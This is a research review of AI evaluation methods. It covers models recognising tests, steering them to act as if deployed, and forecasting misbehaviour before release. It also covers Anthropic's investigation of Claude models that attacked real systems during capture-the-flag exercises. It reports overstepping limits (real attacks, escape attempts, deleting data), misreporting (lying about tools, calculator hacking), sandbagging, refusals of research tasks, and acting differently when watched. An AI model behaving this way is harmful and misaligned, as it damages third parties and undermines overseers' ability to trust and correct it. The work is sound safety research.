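Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tried to make a simulation that models couldn't recognise as one. They wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In a typical task, the assistant had to help make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some versions that model was the assistant itself. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

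The simulation ran on Petri, with a different scaffold (the instructions and tools around the model). To build it, they inspected the requests that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, sends in ordinary use, and copied its tools and the way it manages long conversations. They then checked the result against real use:

1. They collected logs of AISI staff using Claude Code.
2. A language model summarised the task in each log.
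3. They ran those tasks again in the simulation.
4. They showed a model one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to be a test.

The three Claude models performed close to chance. The best was right 62% of the time, and most scored below 50%. Scores below 50% are reassuring if they are noise, but a model that is consistently wrong has noticed a difference between the real and simulated transcripts and misinterpreted it. The real logs came only from Sonnet 4.5, while each model produced its own simulated transcripts, so differences in writing style may have affected the comparison.

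The same models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness caused by an unconvincing environment. Better tools and replies can make the environment convincing, but they can't make a rare, high-stakes task look ordinary. But if the agent's real work included the same tasks, it would suspect a test there too, and the test could still be representative.

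The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An AI judge flagged a few transcripts, but those that people reviewed were all false alarms. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. A model that sabotages research only when it is sure nobody is watching could have passed the test.

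In the study's simulation, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused research tasks they objected to. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when AISI staff asked for help with their actual research. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens in real use, but they show that the refusals weren't confined to the simulation.

### Steering a model to act as if deployed

Another approach changes the model's activations instead of the test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) used it in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They needed a model whose behaviour in tests and in deployment was already known, so they trained one to write type hints only in tests. Type hints are optional notes in Python code on what kind of data a variable holds. They first trained the model on documents describing this behaviour, then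 to produce it.

To build the steering vector, they went back to the original model, which had never learned the habit. As Heidari and colleagues describe in their replication, the method uses 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair indicates deployment, for example "You are talking to a real user:", and the other indicates a test, for example "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". If a(x) is the activation at the last word of a prompt x at one layer, the direction is the average difference:

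v = (1/16) Σ [a(deployment prompt) − a(test prompt)]

Heidari and colleagues then scale v to length 1 and add it to the activations while the model runs:

a′ = a + α · m · v / ‖v‖

Here m is the average length of an activation and α is the strength of the push. Suppose each activation had only two numbers and there were two pairs of prompts. The deployment prompts give (5, 1) and (4, 0), and the matching test prompts give (1, 4) and (2, 5). The differences are (4, −3) and (2, −5), so their average, v, is (3, −4), which has length 5. If m is also 5, a push with α = 1 moves the first test prompt's activation from (1, 4) to (4, 0), the same as the second deployment prompt's activation.

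When Hua and colleagues steered the trained model in this way, it wrote code as it did in deployment, even though the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested. Because the vector came from the original model, the researchers could build it without knowing about the habit. A developer could likewise take a vector from an early version of a model and use it on a later one. Heidari and colleagues found some support for this in two Olmo models, where the direction barely changed after the first stage of instruction training. The cosine similarity between later versions was at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction.

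### What else the vector might change

The prompts above differ both in whether the model is in a test and in whether they mention a person or an AI, and the second difference might also change what the model writes. If a steered model misbehaves more often, that doesn't necessarily show how it acts in deployment. Steering that makes a fake email seem real could also make the model less suspicious of scams, which alone would make it do worse on a phishing test.

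Nguyen and colleagues' results show why steering experiments need controls. They told Llama-3.3-70B to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, then tried to recover the lost accuracy. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of it, and the best sparse autoencoder feature recovered 25%. But a feature for Japanese emoticons, chosen as an unrelated control, recovered 21.8%. Most of the relevant features' apparent success could therefore have come from disrupting the instruction to sandbag, whatever the features meant. Nayan and colleagues had better results with small Gemma models, where steering affected three tasks but random directions didn't.

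Strong pushes can also stop a model from responding, as sometimes happened with Qwen3-32B in Heidari and colleagues' experiments. Pushing models towards the test side made them mention tests more often, but pushing them towards deployment didn't reliably make them mention tests less, partly because they rarely mentioned them to begin with.

Hua and colleagues could confirm that steering worked because they had chosen the correct answer themselves. When a behaviour arises naturally, nobody knows how the deployed model behaves, and the test is supposed to find that out. Researchers could check whether steering works in such cases by taking a harmless behaviour that is common in real use, such as adding comments to code, and seeing whether steering moves its rate in tests towards the real one. Success would make the method more credible for that model, though a dangerous behaviour might respond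 differently.

Like the behaviours planted in AuditBench, this habit may be easier to change than a natural one. The model learned it from documents stating outright that it used type hints in tests, while a natural habit might depend on cues outside the direction the researchers steer.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. Anthropic ran them in long audits and in honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a tempting chance to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite Sonnet 4.5 and o3 as models whose awareness of tests has already influenced alignment results.

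*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for the latest figures, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's activations represented the situation as a test and that this seemed to shape a real choice.

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
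|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These readings were taken without steering, so they can't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card barely estimates whether awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Running the same audits without steering, with steering, and with random steering of the same strength would help to answer that. In June 2026 Anthropic said that awareness had so far only modestly affected Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, though that model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier ones.

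Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives an example of what the readings can add. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, the model gave sensible support to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned grading, but a natural language autoencoder described the activations with phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". This conversation does not show whether the model would have behaved as well with a real user. The descriptions may also be wrong in places, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found.

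### Taking a real setting for a test

Conversely, a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation may do things it would otherwise consider too harmful. Some models have mistaken the real internet for a simulated one. Anthropic now scores how often models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that their situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5. In some transcripts that Anthropic examined with the autoencoder, an early version of Mythos 5.1 represented its environment as fake and as a test of whether it would refuse, then complied anyway.

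Steering a model towards deployment would hide this problem, because it shows what the model does when it treats the setting as real. Let q be the share of real cases that the model takes for tests, b₁ its rate of harmful actions in those cases and b₂ its rate in the rest. The overall rate in deployment is:

q · b₁ + (1 − q) · b₂

With invented values of 5% for q, 20% for b₁ and 1% for b₂, the overall rate is 1.95%. A perfectly steered test would give a rate of 1%, missing about half the harm. To estimate the full rate, a developer would also need to measure how the model behaves when it thinks nothing is real, and how often it thinks so in actual use.

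### Making the test more realistic

Improving the simulation avoids some of these difficulties. It works for models whose activations only the company can access, and it doesn't risk damaging the model's abilities. Sonnet 4.5 rated AISI's version of Petri less test-like than the original in 74% of comparisons.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* combines the two approaches. A probe scores how realistic each prompt looks to the model, software rewrites the prompt to look more like real use while keeping its meaning, and a judge compares the model's answers to both versions. On 371 role-playing prompts, rewriting raised the average realism score by 30%. But if the probe responds mainly to format, the higher score may only mean that the prompts look less like an exam. Rewriting can also affect answers by itself. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions about whether a model was under its developers'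 oversight, even the mildest paraphrasing significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models.

In one case, a sentence telling Llama-3.3-70B that it was deployed recovered 83% of the accuracy it had lost by sandbagging, far more than any steering did. But the researchers had instructed the model to sandbag, so the sentence may have worked by countering that instruction. A model that had come to suspect a test on its own might not believe it.

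Making the test realistic is the better first step for an ordinary purchasing or pricing agent, because its developer can copy real tasks and tools. Steering is more useful for rare, high-stakes tasks, where the task itself reveals that it is a test. Similar rates from a realistic test and a steered one are better evidence than either rate alone, because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons.

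### Groups of agents

Little published work examines evaluation awareness in multi-agent simulations. OpenAI's scenarios include a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but OpenAI analyses the reasoning of only one model. AISI simulates colleagues and tools only to test a single assistant.

Groups could make the problem worse, because one agent that recognises the test can tell the others. In AISI's scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned a test 12.7% of the time. If ten agents each independently had that chance of mentioning it, at least one would do so 74% of the time. Steering would also be harder, because the researchers would need access to every agent's activations, and a steered agent could still read a message from another agent saying that the market was fake.

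Vaid's method of planting cheats would suit this question. Researchers could run many copies of a simulated market, insert the message "this is a simulation" into a random half of them, and compare how often the agents fix prices. A large difference would show that beliefs about the test affect collusion, but a small one would be harder to interpret, since the agents might have recognised the simulation without the message.

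## Forecasts checked against real use

A realistic simulation, a steered model and a probe can each produce an estimate of how a model will behave in use. Researchers can check the estimate directly by recording it before the model's release, then measuring the same behaviour in the same way afterwards. Without that record, they could too easily fit a vague result to later events. They could interpret widespread arson in a simulated town as a prediction of almost any misconduct by a real agent, whereas a forecast that 35 in 100,000 replies will misreport a web search is specific enough to be proved wrong.

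A forecast also needs to be more accurate than the assumption that nothing will change. Successive models from one developer often behave alike, so that assumption may be nearly correct, and it requires no testing.

In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's records to test forecasts of this kind on the company's GPT-5 series (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

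### Replaying real conversations

The researchers pick user messages at random from people's conversations with the current model and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that show each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users.

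In the formula Σ D(x)f(x), D is the mix of inputs and f is the chance of misbehaviour on each input. Deployment simulation takes D from the old model's users and f from the new model. This works if people use the new model much as they used the old one.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

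### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error as a factor:

error = max(forecast / actual rate, actual rate / forecast)

An error of 2 means the forecast was double or half the actual rate. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
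|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

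The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools, the rate of which tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score for each category was

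−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of cases among N real replies. Lower is better. This score gives the most weight to common behaviours, so the success on lying about tools and the failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The 8 of 11 result makes the simulation look better than it is, because assuming no change is by definition off by at least that factor in those categories. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

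The researchers filed a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a new set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. In 11 of 20 categories, the first set was more accurate than an assumption of no change, but it had no significant advantage overall.

### Predicting the direction of change

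OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the older tests predicted 7 (54%). When the researchers included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 and the older tests on 16.

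Three of the older tests' six large misses concerned extremism, where those tests had recorded no failures for any of the models and so predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the older tests 7 of 10, a difference that is far from conclusive. Only four of the 13 changes come from GPT-5.4. The others come from earlier releases, for which the researchers ran the simulation after the fact.

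The older tests don't give a rate directly, so Williams and colleagues fitted a curve relating the tests' scores to the rates of earlier models. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer to the real rates than the curve's in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the curve after seeing the results. The correction made the older tests look better. Before it, the simulation's forecasts had been closer in 8 of the 9 categories.

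Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between the forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others and any method that identifies the common ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5 across all releases, and assuming no change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also gives a median of about 1.5.

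The evidence therefore supports using the simulation to spot large changes, which matter most to a developer deciding on a release. It doesn't yet support relying on any single rate.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 twice, once on old conversations with GPT-5.2 and once on real conversations with GPT-5.4. The second run has the right mix of conversations, so apart from chance, any gap between its rate and the actual rate must come from the setting. The gap between the two runs shows the effect of the changed mix.

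Suppose a behaviour occurs in 40 of every 100,000 replies in real use, 20 in the run on GPT-5.4's conversations, and 25 in the run on GPT-5.2's. The setting then produces an error of a factor of 2, and the mix produces an error of a factor of 1.25. These errors work in opposite directions, so the forecast is off by a factor of only 1.6. A forecast can therefore look good because two errors partly cancel.

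In the actual study, the setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect setting, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask. But GPT-5.4 came out about three months after GPT-5.2 and did broadly the same job, whereas a model with new tools could attract conversations that the old records don't contain. Under the same model, rates often changed more from week to week than they did between releases, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

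### Finding a behaviour nobody was tracking

The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. The best example is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, although the forecast of its rate was the worst for any behaviour. When the researchers later simulated that release, an automated search of the replies found calculator hacking, so the method would have revealed it beforehand.

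For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found no new misbehaviour. The study was large enough to find any new kind that occurred in more than about 3 of 100,000 replies, assuming the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The search rediscovered one behaviour, which is only weak evidence for that assumption.

### Real conversations don't look like tests

Because the conversations are real up to the last reply, they contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests, compared with 98.9–100% for standard tests, including programming benchmarks and tests for scheming. The classifier seemed to respond mainly to format, such as exam-style questions, as Devbunova's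 probe did.

The models' written reasoning shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 0.007% of simulated conversations, 0.018% of real ones and 26.8% of the scheming tests. The simulated rate is oddly lower than the real one. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models mention tests when a tool fails unexpectedly, and that such failures were more common in real use than in the simulation.

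This approach avoids the main difficulty with steering, which is that changing a model's activations may have unknown side effects. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here, and a new model continuing an older model's conversation might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style.

### Programming agents and simulated tools

An agent's next step may involve hundreds of tool calls, and a tester can't risk letting an unreleased model delete real files. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent.

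To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model:

- the record of what had originally happened, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might tell them apart more often. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulation as it had in the original work.

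Later simulations scored somewhat lower on realism. The simulated version won 42% of comparisons in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both used a newer model as the judge, so the lower scores may reflect the change of judge rather than a worse simulator.

Awareness of tests is a bigger concern with Astra. Its reasoning included references to being tested in 9.6% of simulated programming tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. Even so, near-perfect realism in simulations of ordinary chat doesn't guarantee equally realistic simulations of agent tasks.

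### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also included forecasts, with a warning that some estimates had significant biases. By July, the company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the actual rates. A developer that wants a track record for its forecasts has to keep an old version of its measuring software running until the actual rates are known.

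The GPT-5.6 forecasts compare a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5. If the simulation halves every rate, this comparison still gives the right percentage change. OpenAI predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It didn't correct for the number of comparisons. At its threshold of p < 0.1, 20 comparisons would produce about two apparent changes by chance.

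One forecast about agents was checked against real use. In simulated programming work, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. Monitoring of employees' use of the model showed an increase of similar size. This is the closest result to a confirmed forecast of agents' behaviour, but it is only partly independent because some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of the same model.

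For Astra, the simulation covered 54,218 programming tasks and predicted a fall in such actions, from 73 under GPT-5.6 Sol to 34. Tests designed to provoke failures showed larger improvements. In simulated office work without instructions on when to ask for confirmation, the share of tasks with a harmful outcome fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. In another test, the share of runs in which the model tried to get around a warning fell from 64% to 19%. All three showed improvement, but the simulation's predicted rate for Astra was 0.063%, less than a fiftieth of the rate in the office test. Only the simulation is meant to estimate how often a problem will occur in ordinary work.

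### Forecasts by outside researchers

Only OpenAI has its users' conversations, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main study. Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate.

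An outsider could use this to tell a common problem from a rare one, or to compare models from different companies. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. The average error for misaligned conduct was 3.1 without that reasoning and 2.5 with it, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Long interactions, groups and rare disasters

The main study simulates one reply. Preliminary experiments with several turns didn't improve the forecasts, but they only covered ordinary chat. When an agent runs for weeks, its early choices determine what it faces later. In Emergence World, the Claude agents began lying only after nine days, so a single reply on day one would not have revealed this.

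Forecasting is harder still for groups of agents. The method replaces one reply in a chat and stops there, so the rest of the record stays intact. But in a market, rivals respond to the new agent's first email, and the old record is soon no longer a guide to the messages the agent will receive. If the rivals also switch to the new model, the mix of messages may change even faster.

Simulations mostly cannot forecast rare disasters. OpenAI puts the limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. If the simulation found no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, by the 3/n rule. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This would help only if the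 old conversations include the kind of situation that leads to the disaster.

### What agents did on Moltbook

AI agents have already interacted in public on a large scale on Moltbook, a discussion site resembling Reddit that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people mostly watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents.

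In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the communities they posted in, and enforced those norms on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a larger share than is typical of human communities.

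Some of this resembles what earlier simulations found. Akkil and colleagues saw agents' conduct change with the norms around them, and Vaid found that agents copied work marked as accepted. But neither study forecast what would happen on a public site, and none of the simulations described so far produced a number that could be tested against the Moltbook data, such as the share of votes that the top posts would receive. The resemblance is a reason to try such a forecast, but it does not count as a successful one.

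The observations also have more than one explanation. Agents might adopt a community's norms because other agents reward them, or because agents with similar instructions choose the same communities. Owners can also tell their agents what to post. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the activity is social at all or an "as-if performance", and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the site's novelty and speed make network analysis less certain. Researchers could test the effect of rewards more directly by randomly giving some new posts an extra vote and tracking what their authors post next.

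### Forecasts from internals and from simulated groups

Of the studies described so far, only OpenAI's compares rates forecast for a new model with rates measured after its release. In the studies of model internals, researchers tested probes on new examples or checked whether an auditor could find a planted behaviour. Among the group simulations, Rose and colleagues tested their collusion detectors on further simulated tasks, and Akkil and colleagues suggested only afterwards that a world's first week might predict its end. The results of these other studies may still carry over to real use.

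A forecast based on internals would be fairly easy to add, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra already run with classifiers that read their activations and can stop an unsafe answer. OpenAI could record how often these classifiers raise an alarm on simulated replies before a release, then measure the rate again in real use. This would test whether the simulated alarm rate predicts the real one, but not whether the alarms are correct.

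A classifier that reads activations would also provide a second measurement that doesn't depend on what the model writes. The graders in OpenAI's study detect misaligned conduct partly by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. If that continues, both the forecasts and the checks after release will miss more misconduct, because they use the same graders. The forecast and observed rates could then agree closely while both were too low.

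To test forecasts about groups, a company that runs many agents could restart them in a simulation from a saved point in their real work, let them continue for a day, and compare the result with what happened that day. Doing this first with the current model would show how quickly the simulation drifts from reality. A forecast for the new model would be worth recording only after that test.

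## Investigations that used both approaches on real incidents

Restarting an agent from a saved point can also help investigators explain a past failure. In several incidents in 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real systems outside the tests. Investigators then reran parts of the recorded runs, questioned the models and, in some cases, read their activations. The results are case reports, which can help explain why an incident happened but not how often similar incidents will happen elsewhere.

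Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, each involving a different Claude model. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. Each was told in its instructions that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet.

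In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's system. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

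On July 30, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had dropped that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

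### Reading the reasoning

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. At one point it wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that attacking the real site would be wrong, then that it was fairly confident the site was simulated. When outside security scanners installed its package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

To test whether the model could have recognised the evidence, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real (three cases). It had described 72% as part of the simulation and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

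This comparison probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies whether each result was real, but nobody asked the original model during the run. The original model also had a legitimate reason for doubt that the copies lacked, because its instructions said there was no internet access. Giving the copies those instructions along with each result would be a fairer test.

The research model is a somewhat better comparison because it spent part of its run deliberately testing whether the internet was real. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real, while the model had judged 31% of it to be real.

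### Asking questions partway through

The researchers also cut the recorded runs short at many points and inserted a question for the model to answer. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to 15% by about step 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around step 1,400.

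The software summarised the model's record twice to save space. The rate fell to near zero after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second, so the answers may have depended partly on what each summary kept.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when a question was presented as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13% of ordinary answers). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5% to 1–2% without any new evidence.

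These answers can't all be honest reports of one stable belief. They may not be reports of a belief at all, since a model could compose a new answer to fit each question.

Opus 4.7's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's system, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission. The follow-up may have led the model to consider the question more carefully, or it may have signalled which answer the researchers expected.

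### Resampling edited transcripts

Resampling does not rely on the model's account of itself. Fish and colleagues used it on pricing agents by editing the agents' notes. In the incident investigation, the researchers edited the model's input, let the model continue for several turns, and had another language model check what the first one did.

The investigators first gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that a system was real or fake, such as a genuine or false security certificate. When it was about to commit to its plan, evidence that the system was real raised the share of continuations in which it said the system was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test in about 45% of continuations, whichever evidence it saw. At an earlier point, it acted outside the test in 74% to 89% of continuations.

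The researchers then added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and wasn't a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Mythos 5 stopped when it was told plainly that the target was real, but not when it was warned that the target might be. It may have been willing to risk harming real systems until it had proof, or it may have kept treating the target as fake while writing that it could be real. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Either would be dangerous on the real internet, where systems seldom carry a notice that they aren't part of a test.

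A reminder that only the named systems were in scope worked best when it was recent. It stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it came immediately before the next action, in 55% when the model had taken one turn since reading it, and in 40% after three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity creates a kind of momentum.

Opus 4.7 responded more to information about permission than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited continuations. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate at about 67%. A notice forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and in those cases the model mostly just read pages or data. A direct note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

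Resampling also changed how the research model's run looked. In the recorded run, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. But when the researchers restarted the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If each set of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance that the model would stop within 100 actions would be

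1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. In another rerun, the researchers let the model abandon the task without penalty if its environment failed. It then always gave up within four turns of losing its original target, so having no way to quit seems to have contributed to the attack.

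These reruns start from records that already contain bad behaviour, which may encourage more. In the longer reruns, another Claude model also invented the tools' replies. The rates are therefore better for comparing one edit with another than for estimating how often a new run would go wrong.

### Reading the activations

The researchers used two tools to look for thoughts that the models hadn't written down. One was the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short descriptions. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. To build a template for "probably", for example, researchers collect N passages containing the word, record the activation hᵢ just before it in each, and take the average:

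t = (1/N) Σ hᵢ

If a new activation is close to t, the model may be representing uncertainty even if its text sounds confident. The tool gives only a score for each word, so it can't show what the model is uncertain about.

When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly elevated at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. Similarly, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called it simulated. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was using a simulated payment page, but the description mentioned a real checkout page.

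There are less worrying explanations. "Real" in such a description might mean only that a working page had loaded instead of an error message. The description could also be false. Anthropic reports no matched control for the 19%, although it does for the template lens result. A useful control would be the same rate in runs where the model is correct that everything is simulated.

The autoencoder also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" for some of the model's answers to follow-up questions. The signal was stable in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. But the model was arguing that it was in a simulation, so the phrases may only have summarised what it wrote.

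The research model provides a better comparison. Its activations showed the signal in 10 of 210 answers where it said it wouldn't attack a real target but then carried on with the task. They showed no reliable signal in the answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

Anthropic says the findings for Mythos 5 are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. This assessment seems right. The activations provided a hint of unspoken doubt that the text alone could not have provided, but the researchers would have reached much the same conclusions without them. They also don't report any steering, such as strengthening the model's representation of a real environment to see whether the model stopped. That would have tested whether the apparent doubt could affect its actions.

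### Rebuilding the scenario

Finally, the researchers built new simulations that reproduced parts of the incidents and ran eight Claude models through them from the start. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. A run counted as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted malicious software or broke into a third party's system. A second set of tasks, in ordinary programming and data work, tested whether models would try to escape a restricted environment.

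| Model | Severely harmful capture-the-flag runs | Runs with an attempt to leave the restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
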